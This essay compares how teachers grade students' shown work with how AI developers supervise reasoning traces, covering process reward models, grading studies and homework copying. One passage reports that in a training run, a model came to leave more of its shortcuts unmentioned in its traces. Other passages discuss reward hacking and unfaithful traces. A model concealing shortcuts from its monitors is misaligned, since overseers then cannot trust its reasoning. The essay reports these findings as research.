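# Grading Students' Shown Work: What the Evidence Implies for Supervising AI Reasoning

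## What shown work and process supervision are meant to reveal

Shown work is the written steps that a student hands in with an answer. Teachers ask for it because they can learn little from an answer alone about how the student reached it. The student may have reasoned it out, copied it, used a memorised method, or settled on it first and written a justification afterwards.

AI developers have a similar problem. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and current models often write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can train or select a model by whether its final answer is right (outcome supervision) or by judging the individual steps of the trace (process supervision).

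Teachers and AI developers both use written steps to infer something about the author. In testing research, validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. A grader can accurately count the correct lines in a solution, but the count may still be a poor measure of whether the student understood them.

### How teachers score shown work

In many mathematics examinations, examiners give method marks for a correct step or approach, separately from credit for the final answer. Suppose a four-mark question asks for the cost of fencing a garden 12 metres by 7 metres at £4 a metre. The mark scheme might offer a method mark for adding the sides and doubling, an accuracy mark for 38 metres, a method mark for multiplying the perimeter by 4, and an accuracy mark for £152.

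Suppose a student writes 2 × (12 + 7) = 36, then 36 × 4 = 144. A grader who checks only the final answer gives no marks. Under the mark scheme, the student loses the mark for 38 but keeps both method marks. Many schemes would also award the last mark, because £144 follows correctly from the wrong perimeter. British examiners call this "follow through" or "error carried forward". The student would then get three marks out of four, losing only one for the slip.

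A student who writes only the wrong answer, "144", gets zero because the grader can't tell whether the student guessed or made an arithmetic slip. If the student writes only the correct answer, "152", some schemes give full marks and others require the method. These schemes disagree about whether the student must show correct reasoning to earn points or the grader must find an error to deduct them.

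When a task has no standard line of working, as with an essay or an open-ended proof, graders often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what earns credit under each. With some rubrics, graders score each criterion separately and add up the points, while with others they assign one overall level. Both kinds require judgement, and graders differ in how much unwritten reasoning they will fill in for a student.

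Software now does some of this grading. The tutor model in *MathEDU* (2025) classifies a student's answer to a word problem as right or wrong, identifies the incorrect equations in the working, and writes feedback. Developers also use rubrics to train models. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grading model decides whether each criterion is met, and the weighted total becomes the reward for the model being trained.

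### How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model is a model that developers train to score each step of a reasoning trace. In the simplest version, it reads the problem and the steps so far and gives the latest step a probability of being correct. To compare whole solutions, someone has to turn these probabilities into a single number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied them:

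score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each p is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution has no errors. For ten steps at 0.95 each, the product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If one of those steps is at 0.20 instead, the product falls to about 0.13.

Another option is to take the minimum, so that a solution scores only as well as its most doubtful step. A third is to average the steps, which *FunPRM* (2026) describes as typical when a process reward model chooses among solutions. The three rules treat the same solutions quite differently:

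| Solution | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine steps at 0.95, one at 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Averaging is the closest of these to method marks, and a step that is probably wrong barely lowers the average. Such a step lowers the product sharply, but the product also penalises longer solutions, a bias that Lightman and colleagues acknowledged. In their main test, the selected solutions were right 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, so the choice between the two hardly mattered.

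None of these rules has a real equivalent of follow-through credit. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, treat a chain of reasoning as correct only if every step is correct, and hold that steps after an error inherit it. Lightman and colleagues likewise supervised their model only up to the first mistake in each solution. If a process reward model gives the line with "36" a probability of 0.05, the fencing student's solution can score no higher than 0.05 under the product or the minimum, however sensible the multiplication that follows. This is reasonable for finding a correct solution, but it is a harsh test of whether somebody knows how to work out the cost of a fence.

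A step score can mean two different things. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that some process reward models judge whether a step contains an error, while others estimate whether a partial solution can still be completed correctly. To produce the second kind of score, developers can have a model continue from a given step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If seven of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.875. Labeling this way takes much less human time because no one has to read the steps. But Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a step can be wrong even when the right answer is still reachable from it. If a model writes a false line but usually recovers from it, that line would get a high score.

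### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

The two experiments that shaped this field used models far weaker than those of 2026. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they described as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. Working at DeepMind, they used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained one version of the model on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate human-written solutions step by step, which they counted as a process-based method.

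The outcome-based model and the process-based model, which had imitated worked solutions, made final-answer errors at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human annotators then checked the steps in solutions whose final answers were correct. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-based model's. These figures are noisy. The first ranges from 7.9% if both annotators had to object to 31.7% if one objection was enough, and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%. The gap persisted, at 12.4% against 4.4%, when a reward model trained on final answers picked the best of 96 attempts.

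In one of the faulty solutions, the model had to work out how many face masks a man needs for two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, twelve. Training based only on final answers would not penalize that false statement, because the answer was right.

Another result complicates the contrast, because the reward model trained only on final answers matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers.

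Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI took up the comparison in 2023, using more capable models built from GPT-4, harder problems from the MATH dataset and much more human labelling. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The training set held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers showed labellers wrong solutions that the current process reward model rated highly, because they expected obvious errors to teach it little.

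For the test, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model's picks were right 78.2% of the time, more often than those of a reward model trained on outcomes or a simple majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On questions from recent Advanced Placement exams and American high-school mathematics competitions, with 100 candidates each, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome-trained one 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

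The two reward models were trained on different data, so this was not a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller one in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and only the type of supervision varied, and process supervision again did better. But they measured success only by final answers, and they never trained the solution-writing model on the reward models' scores. Their result is good evidence that checking steps helps to find right answers. They did not test whether the model had used those steps to reach its answers.

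### Choosing, rewarding and monitoring

In 2026, most training for reasoning is still based on outcome supervision, at least where a computer can check the result. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers compare mathematical answers with known solutions and run generated code against tests, so nobody has to inspect each response. Human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning traces grow longer.

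Much of the recent work on process reward models tries to do without human step labels. Fan and colleagues had a small model judge each step of a solution and then the solution as a whole, and rewarded it only for getting the overall verdict right. After training on 3,200 solutions, it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training for the task. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels from 2023 scored 56.5, though it started from a different base model. The method did less well outside mathematics. On records of models using tools to complete tasks, it located the first error about 49% of the time, up from 44% without the training.

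Developers can put judgements about steps to three uses, and an error by the judge has different consequences in each.

A process reward model can be used to choose among solutions. A model writes many solutions, the process reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model that wrote them, but searching through more candidates makes it more likely that a wrong solution will get a high score. Lightman and colleagues saw a little of this on their easiest problems, where the outcome-trained reward model's choices got slightly worse as the number of candidates increased. The process reward model's choices from the same solutions did not get worse.

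When scores are used as rewards during training, they change the model, and whatever raises the score becomes more common. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are reliable if the checker is, but they don't show which steps helped, while process reward models give denser feedback but can be biased, badly calibrated or open to gaming. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K and rewarded it either for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution or for its final answer. The step-rewarded model reached 63.73% accuracy, against 53.75% for the answer-rewarded one. Yet on a 45-question sample, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's traces were logically well formed, against 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that rewarding steps may not produce good reasoning. Pressure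 on traces can also teach a model not to mention its shortcuts. In a Google training run quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Developers can also monitor traces, reading them for signs of trouble without rewarding or penalising what they find. For this they need a faithful trace, one that reflects what actually led the model to its answer. An unfaithful trace is good enough for someone who only wants a correct proof, provided its steps hold up, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model is cheating.

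### Three questions inside one grade

A grade on shown work combines the answers to three questions: whether the steps are valid, whether they produced the answer, and whether the student understands them. When a student reasons well and writes everything down, the answer to all three is yes, which is probably why teachers so often give a single mark for all of them. But in the cases that teachers worry about, the answer may be yes to one question and no to another.

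| | Are the steps valid? | Did they produce the author's answer? | Does the author understand them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | As valid as the source | No | Often not |
| Post-hoc justification | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Rote procedure | Yes, on a familiar problem | Yes | No |
| Good reasoning with a slip | All but one | Yes | Yes |

Post-hoc justification is reasoning written to support an answer the author had already chosen. It need not involve dishonesty or a lack of understanding. A strong student may see the answer to a geometry problem at once and then write a valid proof that they fully understand, even though the proof played no part in finding the answer.

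A rote procedure is a memorised method used without understanding why it works or when it applies. For example, a student might divide ¾ by ½ by turning the second fraction over and multiplying, and get 1½. Every line is valid and helped to produce the answer, so a grader would find nothing to mark down. If the student has no idea why the method works, the result is a false positive, a correct answer from someone who lacks the understanding it is taken to show.

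*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of language models' reasoning traces that readers tend to assume occur together. To test the first, causal importance, the researchers cut a trace short at successive points, made the model answer each time, and measured how much its probability of giving the original answer changed. If cutting the trace changes nothing, the answer did not depend on it. The second property, sufficiency, bears on whether an outsider could check the trace. To test it, the researchers removed the answer from the trace and checked whether a different model gave the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

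They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on final answers in 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning task. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, on a scale where zero means that the answer does not depend on the trace at all. On one matrix-manipulation task, the model's answers improved while its traces shrank to vague plans. The model is tiny by current standards, so the proportions may not hold for larger ones. Causal importance and sufficiency can still differ in larger models, because a trace can be easy to check without affecting the answer, or affect the answer while leaving out what a reader would need.

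As Yu and colleagues say, sufficiency is a lenient measure because a trace can score well on it without containing every necessary step. Neither measure tests understanding, since a model that faithfully applies a memorised method line by line would do well on both. A process reward model that judges steps checks only whether they are valid.

### When good work is evidence of reasoning

A teacher who sees valid work and concludes that the student reasoned is making a bet, and Bayes' rule gives the odds. The rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

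P(reasoned | valid work) = P(valid work | reasoned) × P(reasoned) ÷ P(valid work)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 students in a class of 100 reason for themselves and the other 20 copy. Of those who reason, 90% show valid work, compared with 30% of those who copy, perhaps because most of the copiers took only the answer and had to make up the steps. That makes 72 reasoners and 6 copiers with valid work, so the probability that a student with valid work reasoned is 72 ÷ 78, or about 92%. The work was informative because the teacher would have put the probability at 80% before looking at it.

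Now suppose that the copiers have found a source with full working, and 90% of them show valid work. The students with valid work are now 72 reasoners and 18 copiers, so 80% of them reasoned. The work is still valid, but it no longer helps the teacher identify who reasoned, because copiers now produce it as often as reasoners do. If copiers produced it more often, say 98% of the time because the source has no errors, valid work would count slightly against a student, lowering the chance that they reasoned to about 79%.

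Language models may be closer to the class with the good source, because they learn from enormous amounts of text that includes worked solutions, and developers can directly train how their shown work looks. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to write one step per line, and said this was meant to teach the format and no new skills. If a model would write a tidy derivation whether or not it had used one, we can learn little from the tidiness about how it got the answer.

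The same arithmetic applies to a teacher who treats poor work as a sign of copying. In the original class, 8 reasoners and 14 copiers fail to show valid work, so a teacher who accuses all 22 is wrong about 8 of them, more than a third. Once the copiers have the better source, only 2 of them fail to show valid work, but the same 8 reasoners still do, so 8 of the 10 accusations are false.

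## How graders credit reasoning that is missing or wrong

Students often write a correct equation without justifying it, or reach a correct answer through a faulty argument. In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) examined how graders deal with both. They interviewed 30 physics instructors at colleges and universities in Minnesota and asked each to give five student solutions to the same exam problem a score out of ten.

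In the problem, someone whirls a stone weighing 18 newtons on a string, in a vertical circle with a radius of 0.65 metres. They let go when the stone is moving straight up, and it has to reach 23 metres above the lowest point of the circle. How hard must they pull on the string as the stone passes the lowest point? Conservation of energy gives the speed there, v² = 2gh, with h = 23 metres. The string has to support the stone's weight W and also bend its path into a circle of radius r, so the force is

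F = W + mv²/r = W(1 + 2h/r) = 18 × (1 + 46/0.65) ≈ 1,292 newtons

Two of the five solutions reached this answer in very different ways. One included a diagram and an explanation, but the student had misread the situation and treated the stone as moving at a constant speed. Mistakes like these can cancel exactly. A student who measures the 23 metres from the point of release gets a speed that is too high for that point but correct for the lowest point. If the student then assumes that the speed never changes, the final answer is right.

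The other solution was a few lines of equations with no explanation. The explained solution contains the same equations, with at most trivial changes. The student who wrote the brief solution may therefore have reasoned correctly or made the same two mistakes without writing them down.

Of the thirty instructors, twelve scored the explained solution higher, thirteen scored the brief one higher, and five scored them equally. A student graded by one of those thirteen would have done better to leave the explanation out. Differences between individual instructors were larger than differences between types of institution. The researchers had drawn boxes around the errors to save time, so the scores reflect how instructors treat errors they know about, not how many they would have missed.

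### Who has to prove what

Henderson and colleagues analysed the interviews with the six instructors from a research university in detail. All six were reluctant to take points off work that might be correct. Five wanted to see reasoning to help them tell whether the student understood. Five also tended to assume that the student had reasoned correctly, even where the page didn't show it. One of them said that the student who wrote the brief solution "had in mind exactly what I had in mind".

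Four of the six instructors expressed all three themes, which conflict when a solution is correct but unexplained. The researchers described how instructors settled this conflict in terms of a burden of proof. If the burden is on the student, the student earns points only by giving explicit evidence of correct knowledge and procedure. If it is on the instructor, the instructor deducts points only for explicit evidence of incorrect knowledge or procedure.

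| Instructor | Explained solution with errors | Brief solution | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | On the student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | On the instructor |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | On the instructor |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | On the instructor |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | On the instructor |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | On the instructor |

Instructor 4 gave the explained solution full marks and the brief one only 7, but, like instructors 3 and 6, believed that the student who wrote the brief solution understood the physics. This instructor took points off because the student broke a rule that students must show their reasoning. The same score can come from doubt about the student's understanding or from a penalty for poor presentation, so we can't tell from the scores alone where an instructor placed the burden of proof. The researchers inferred it from interviews with only six instructors, so it is best treated as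 a useful description rather than a measured cause.

When the burden of proof is on the instructor, explaining is risky for students because graders can deduct points for mistakes in an explanation but not for gaps. Henderson and colleagues suggested that instructors either consistently put the burden on students or treat the solution as a scientific argument and base a large part of the score on its quality. Under either approach, the explained solution would get partial credit and the brief one would get very little.

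We can't tell from the study whether those scores would be more accurate, because nobody established whether the student who wrote the brief solution understood the physics. A 4 is reasonable as a score for the understanding shown on the page, though a 10 may be a reasonable guess at what the student actually understood.

Chemistry instructors are divided in much the same way. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) had 29 of them grade real exam answers, and recorded whether each grader inferred understanding the student hadn't written down or judged only what was on the page. Both kinds of grader defended their approach as the fair one. Among the more experienced graders, those who inferred gave scores about 11 percentage points higher on average, after allowing for differences between the answers. The difference was not significant among first-year graduate instructors.

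### Whether training changes graders

At large American universities, graduate teaching assistants do much of the grading in introductory physics. *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices* (Marshman, Maries and colleagues, 2016) studied 43 of them on a training course, using the same stone problem. Almost all said that grading should help students learn from their mistakes, but when they graded, most of their considerations were about correctness.

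The course included group discussions of how to grade, but no rubric. *Instructional Goals and Grading Practices of Graduate Students after One Semester* (Henderson, Marshman and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores that 18 of the assistants gave at the start and end of the semester. Their average for the brief solution rose from 7.7 to 8.3, and the average for the explained one fell from 7.0 to 6.6. By the end, 61% preferred the brief solution. The 30 instructors' averages had been closer, at 8.0 for the brief solution and 7.7 for the explained one.

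Some assistants did start to ask for more evidence. At the start, 7 of the 43 (16%) marked the brief solution down for not showing the student's thinking, and at the end 6 of the 18 (33%) did. Others became more lenient. Of the ten assistants who gave reasons for their final scores, four still preferred the brief solution or had come to prefer it. Those four raised their average score for it from 6.5 to 9.8, saying that they could follow the working or that students have little time in a quiz. The other six lowered theirs from 6.8 to 5.3. One of them had at first loved the brief solution for having no extra words but later found it too hard to follow.

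*The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (Marshman, Sayer and colleagues, 2021) describes a later course that added a ten-point rubric. The researchers gave 15 assistants the rubric, which allotted 2 points for describing the problem, 2.5 for naming and justifying the physical principles, 3 for applying them properly, 1 for the mathematics and 1.5 for a reasonable answer. For comparison, the researchers also scored the solutions with it themselves.

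| | Assistants, before the rubric | Assistants, using the rubric | Researchers, using the rubric | Assistants, end of semester, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained solution | 7.93 | 7.98 | 6.50 | 8.16 |
| Brief solution | 7.07 | 6.07 | 4.00 | 7.65 |

The rubric lowered the assistants' average score for the brief solution by one point, closing about a third of the gap to the researchers' score. The effect had disappeared by the end of the semester, when the assistants graded without the rubric. At the start, seven assistants preferred the explained solution, six preferred the brief one and two preferred neither. At the end, six preferred the explained solution, five the brief one and four neither, and only one assistant had switched from the brief solution to the explained one. With 15 people and no comparison group, the study could have missed a small effect, but there was no sign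 of a large one.

The assistants also changed what the rubric meant as they used it. It put the burden of proof on the student, but many of them gave credit for reasoning the student hadn't shown. *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues, 2017) reports that 73% of them gave the brief solution credit for stating useful principles and 60% gave it credit for justifying them, though it did neither. In interviews, one assistant said that a student under stress might do part of the work in his head, and so deserved full marks.

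The teaching assistants were stricter in a subject that they found hard themselves. In *Graduate teaching assistants use different criteria when grading*, by Henderson, Marshman and colleagues, they also graded two correct answers to a quantum mechanics problem. The explained answer averaged 8.47 and the brief one 6.57, a gap of 1.9 points, compared with 0.86 for the stone problem. One assistant reasoned that since she could do introductory physics in her mind, her students could too. An assistant said of quantum mechanics that "if they're not writing it down I kind of feel they don't know it". The two problems differ in other ways, so difficulty may not fully explain the larger gap. But graders seem most willing to fill in steps they could have supplied themselves, so expertise may lead them to credit beginners with understanding that the beginners haven't shown.

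### Wrong steps with high scores

Process reward models can also be too generous. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) describes a tendency to give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, which it calls overcredit. The evaluation used PRMBench, which tests how well a model tells correct steps from several kinds of faulty ones. A widely used process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, recognised 95.4% of the correct steps but also accepted 69.3% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, accepted 41.8% of the wrong steps. Another process reward model, GenPRM-7B, was stricter. It accepted only about 26% of the wrong steps but rejected almost half of the correct ones.

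Agrawal and colleagues trace overcredit partly to the training labels. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, since a solution can contain many correct steps before the one that makes it wrong. For a model trained to label each step separately, "correct" is therefore a good guess when the model has little other evidence.

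This is plausible, but some of their own results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. When they trained the Qwen model further on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, still labelling each step separately, accepted errors fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. A short round of extra training may be too little to undo what the model learned from far more data. But a wrong step that resembles a right one is hard to catch even when the labels are balanced.

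Their remedy, PRISM, trains the model on comparisons. The model sees the same unfinished solution with two possible next steps, one correct and one wrong, and has to score the correct one higher. If the scores are r₊ for the correct step and r₋ for the wrong one, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher, and shrinks as the correct step pulls ahead. On the same balanced data, this brought accepted errors down to 61.8%.

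To get harder comparisons without paying for new labels, the researchers took later steps from a solution and presented them too early. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation might appear before the simplifications that lead to it, and the training would treat it as a wrong next step even though it is correct. This puts the burden of proof on the solution's author, because a true statement counts against the solution if the supporting work is missing. After training on this larger set, from easier comparisons to harder ones, the model accepted 47.1% of wrong steps and rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. Its score on the part of PRMBench that tests for missing prerequisites improved slightly, from 57.7 to 62.4.

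Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepted errors do more harm than rejected correct work when a model chooses among many solutions. Suppose that a share p of the candidates is correct, and that the grader accepts a wrong candidate with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. If there are plenty of candidates and the grader picks one that it has accepted, the chance that the pick is correct is

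p(1 − b) ÷ [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

With half the candidates correct, a = 0.2 and b = 0, the chance is 83%, and extra candidates will not raise it. If a is zero, the chance is 100% whatever b is, as long as the grader accepts some correct work. The researchers' conclusion that rejecting correct work merely slows the search is true only for a grader that never accepts an error. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the chance drops to 78%, so a grader that accepts some errors makes worse choices if it becomes harsher on correct work without catching more errors.

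### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds that step and the share of correct solutions it approves. This mean is low if either share is low, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

By this measure, Agrawal and colleagues' training achieved little. The model's score went from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems, from 77.2 to 77.0 on harder ones from the MATH dataset, and from 66.7 to 64.8 on Olympiad problems. The model flagged errors more readily, which is useful for some purposes, but it didn't get better overall at locating them. Fan and colleagues' judge, which scored 85.2, shows that small models can do much better.

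Another difficulty is that an error needn't be final. Current models often notice a mistake and correct it a few lines later, but the PRM800K labels stop at the first error. In September 2026, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, proposed a process reward model that estimates two probabilities at each step. One is that the step breaks a sound solution, and the other is that it repairs a broken one. If q is the probability that the solution is sound so far, then

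new q = q × (1 − break) + (1 − q) × repair

If a solution starts with q = 1 and a step has a break probability of 0.9, q falls to 0.1. If the next step has a repair probability of 0.8 and no risk of a new break, q rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, whereas a product of step scores could never rise.

Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in this way on a fifth of PRM800K plus a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 with only the step labels and 56.2 with only the outcome labels. Removing the repair probability lowered the score slightly, to 64.5.

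The explained solution to the stone problem ends with the right answer, so in this method an outcome label would teach the model that the solution finished in a sound state, even though the student corrected neither mistake. Gan and colleagues reduced this risk by using outcome labels that another language model had filtered for high confidence. That should remove many such cases, unless the filtering model overcredits them too.

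### Claims that a computer can check

Graders have less room for generosity when the work contains claims that a computer can check. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) tested this idea on chess, calling it verifiable process supervision. They first trained language models on 10,000 artificial examples to set out their analysis in a fixed format. For each move it considers, the model states whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play would probably continue, and the chance of winning. A program extracts these claims and checks them against the rules of chess and the calculations of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

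The model gets one reward for its chosen move and another for the accuracy of its claims. Missing claims earn nothing, so a model that names the best move with no analysis gets only the first reward, much as a student who gives only the answer might lose the method marks.

Kim and colleagues compared this with rewarding only the move, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The two versions chose the best move almost equally often, 53.6% of the time with claim-checking and 53.4% without. But the version with claim-checking chose the move that its own analysis rated highest 97.8% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the other version. With a second starting model, the figures were 98.5% and 31.2%. On grade-school mathematics, a much smaller model was about 76% accurate under either method, but claim-checking raised its share of correct arithmetic statements from 65.8% to 90.5%.

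The researchers also tried using the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge the reasoning during training. It scored each trace for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other language models graded the finished systems out of five. GPT-4o gave 2.25 to the model trained with this judge and 3.42 to the claim-checked model, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them 2.65 and 3.50.

Kim and colleagues noticed that the judge-trained model often wrote in an informal "thinking-out-loud" style. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini treated self-questioning as a sign of careful work, whether or not the claims were true. They didn't count how often this happened or test whether the style raised the judge's scores. The comparison also favours claim-checking, because the graders' definition of clarity rewards named moves and win rates, which the fixed format supplies. The gap in Gemini's scores was smaller on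 relevance, at 2.46 against 2.65.

Their other results do give a reason to distrust long, exploratory reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on its moves and let it write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Its move was right 86% of the time when it wrote between 256 and 512 tokens, but only 27% of the time when it wrote more than 1,024. Harder positions may have led to longer traces, but a judge that favoured length would still have favoured the traces that more often ended in a wrong move.

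### What it costs to require proof

Instructors and process reward models can both give credit for missing reasoning, but the causes differ. Instructors imagine the student who wrote the work and draw on what they know of stress, time limits and their own habits. A process reward model's scores depend on its training examples and on how its developers penalised mistakes. The instructors also knew where the errors were and chose how much to forgive, while the process reward models failed to detect them. The comparison works better for gaps in reasoning than for errors, because with both kinds of grader someone has to decide whether a correct line needs support.

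Developers can change what a process reward model accepts by retraining it, as Agrawal and colleagues did, but the teaching assistants went back to their old standards despite a rubric, discussions and a semester of practice. Putting the burden of proof on the author helps only if the grader enforces it and can check what the author supplies. Both conditions held in Kim and colleagues' work on chess. If a judge responds to style, enforcing the requirement can produce more words instead of better reasons.

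Agrawal and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the price. They report what share of the steps accepted by each model were really correct, which implies that about 86% of all the steps in PRMBench are correct. For every 1,000 steps at that rate, the results would be:

| | Errors accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97 | 37 |
| After PRISM training | 66 | 109 |

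The retrained model accepts 31 fewer errors but rejects 72 more correct steps, so it makes more mistakes in total. The change is worth making only if accepting an error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a correct step. Training a model to reject steps that come too early could well make it reject correct steps that are only terse, but the test doesn't measure how often this happened.

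This drawback may matter little when choosing among a model's solutions, because another correct solution is often available. Agrawal and colleagues found that the retrained process reward model chose better than the original from the same candidates. When they used the retrained model to train a small language model, accuracy on grade-school problems was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% using the original, but accuracy on Olympiad problems was slightly lower.

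Under the researchers' rubric, the brief answer to the stone problem would score 4.0, about three points less than the teaching assistants first gave it. A student usually hands in one solution, so one who understood the physics would lose those points for leaving out an explanation they could have given. Henderson and colleagues recognised this in 2004, and advised instructors who want proof of understanding to tell students so beforehand, show them model solutions and give them enough time to write out their reasoning. Kim and colleagues' fixed format similarly specifies which claims a language model needs to write down, without constraining the rest of its working.

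## Copied answers with working attached

If students copy from a source that shows full working, a teacher can't identify them by reading their steps. Researchers who study copying have therefore looked for evidence outside the work, such as how long an answer took or whether the student can do the same work under supervision.

### The MIT homework logs

In autumn 2003, about 400 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did their mechanics homework in Mastering Physics, an online tutor that offered hints and responded to wrong answers. Its logs recorded when each student opened and finished each problem. In *Time to Completion of Web-Based Physics Problems with Tutoring*, Warnakulasooriya, Palazzo and Pritchard (2007) plotted how long students took on 12 problems and found that the students fell into three groups.

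| | Share of students | Median time | Wrong answers per student | Hints per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick responders | about 10% | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Real-time solvers | about 65% | 16.9 minutes | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Delayed solvers | about 25% | 21.2 hours | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The quick responders could have been the best physicists in the class, but several things count against this. On most of the problems, reading the question and typing the answer took more than 2.5 minutes, the usual upper limit for this group. David Pritchard, the physics professor among the researchers, tried five of the problems as fast as he could. He took 7.6 minutes on average and made frequent mistakes, while the quick responders took 1.6 minutes and made few. And students who answered more than half of their problems this quickly scored 1.3 standard deviations below the class average on the final exam,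 which they took on paper. (Pritchard had founded the company that made the tutor, so he had a commercial interest in showing what its logs could do.)

A time limit will miss copiers who wait before entering an answer. On ten of the problems, about 35% of the delayed solvers opened the problem and left without trying anything. When they came back, about a fifth of them only entered the correct answer. They may have solved the problem on paper or got the answer from a friend, and the log would look the same in both cases.

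Palazzo, Lee and colleagues used the logs to measure copying over several years in *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying* (2010). Their method grew out of Palazzo's master's thesis, *Detection, patterns, consequences, and remediation of electronic homework copying* (2006), which describes an algorithm that gave each completed problem a probability of having been copied, based on the student's timing, errors and use of hints. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported in *MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T* (2010) that 10% of the autumn 2003 class copied more than half of their problems and another 10% copied between 30% and 50%. About half the class copied less than 10%.

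Copying increased as each deadline approached and as the semester went on. MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds* reports that the copying rate was three times higher after the midterm exams than in the first three weeks. Two nights before an assignment was due, students who copied little had finished about half of it, while those who copied more than 30% of their problems had finished about 15%.

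The two groups had started the course with similar ability in mathematics and physics. Copying problems that called for an algebraic answer was associated with a decline of two standard deviations on similar exam problems, relative to the rest of the class. A decline that large would take a student from the middle of a typical class to roughly the bottom 2%. But the two-standard-deviation figure is for a hypothetical student who copied everything. The Tech explains that the heaviest copiers copied 62% of their problems on average and scored 1.3 standard deviations below those who copied least, and the researchers extended that trend to 100%.

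Copying was not significantly associated with gains in students' conceptual understanding, as measured by tests at the start and end of the course. Perhaps the homework mainly gave practice in algebraic problem-solving, and students learned the concepts in class. Young-Jin Lee, one of the researchers, argued that copiers learned the topics they hadn't copied, which "strongly implies" that copying caused the decline. Copying probably did contribute, but nobody assigned students to copy, and those who were short of time for homework were probably short of time for revision too. For teachers, it is more useful to know that copied homework gave a false picture of the skill it was meant to exercise, but not necessarily of everything the student knew.

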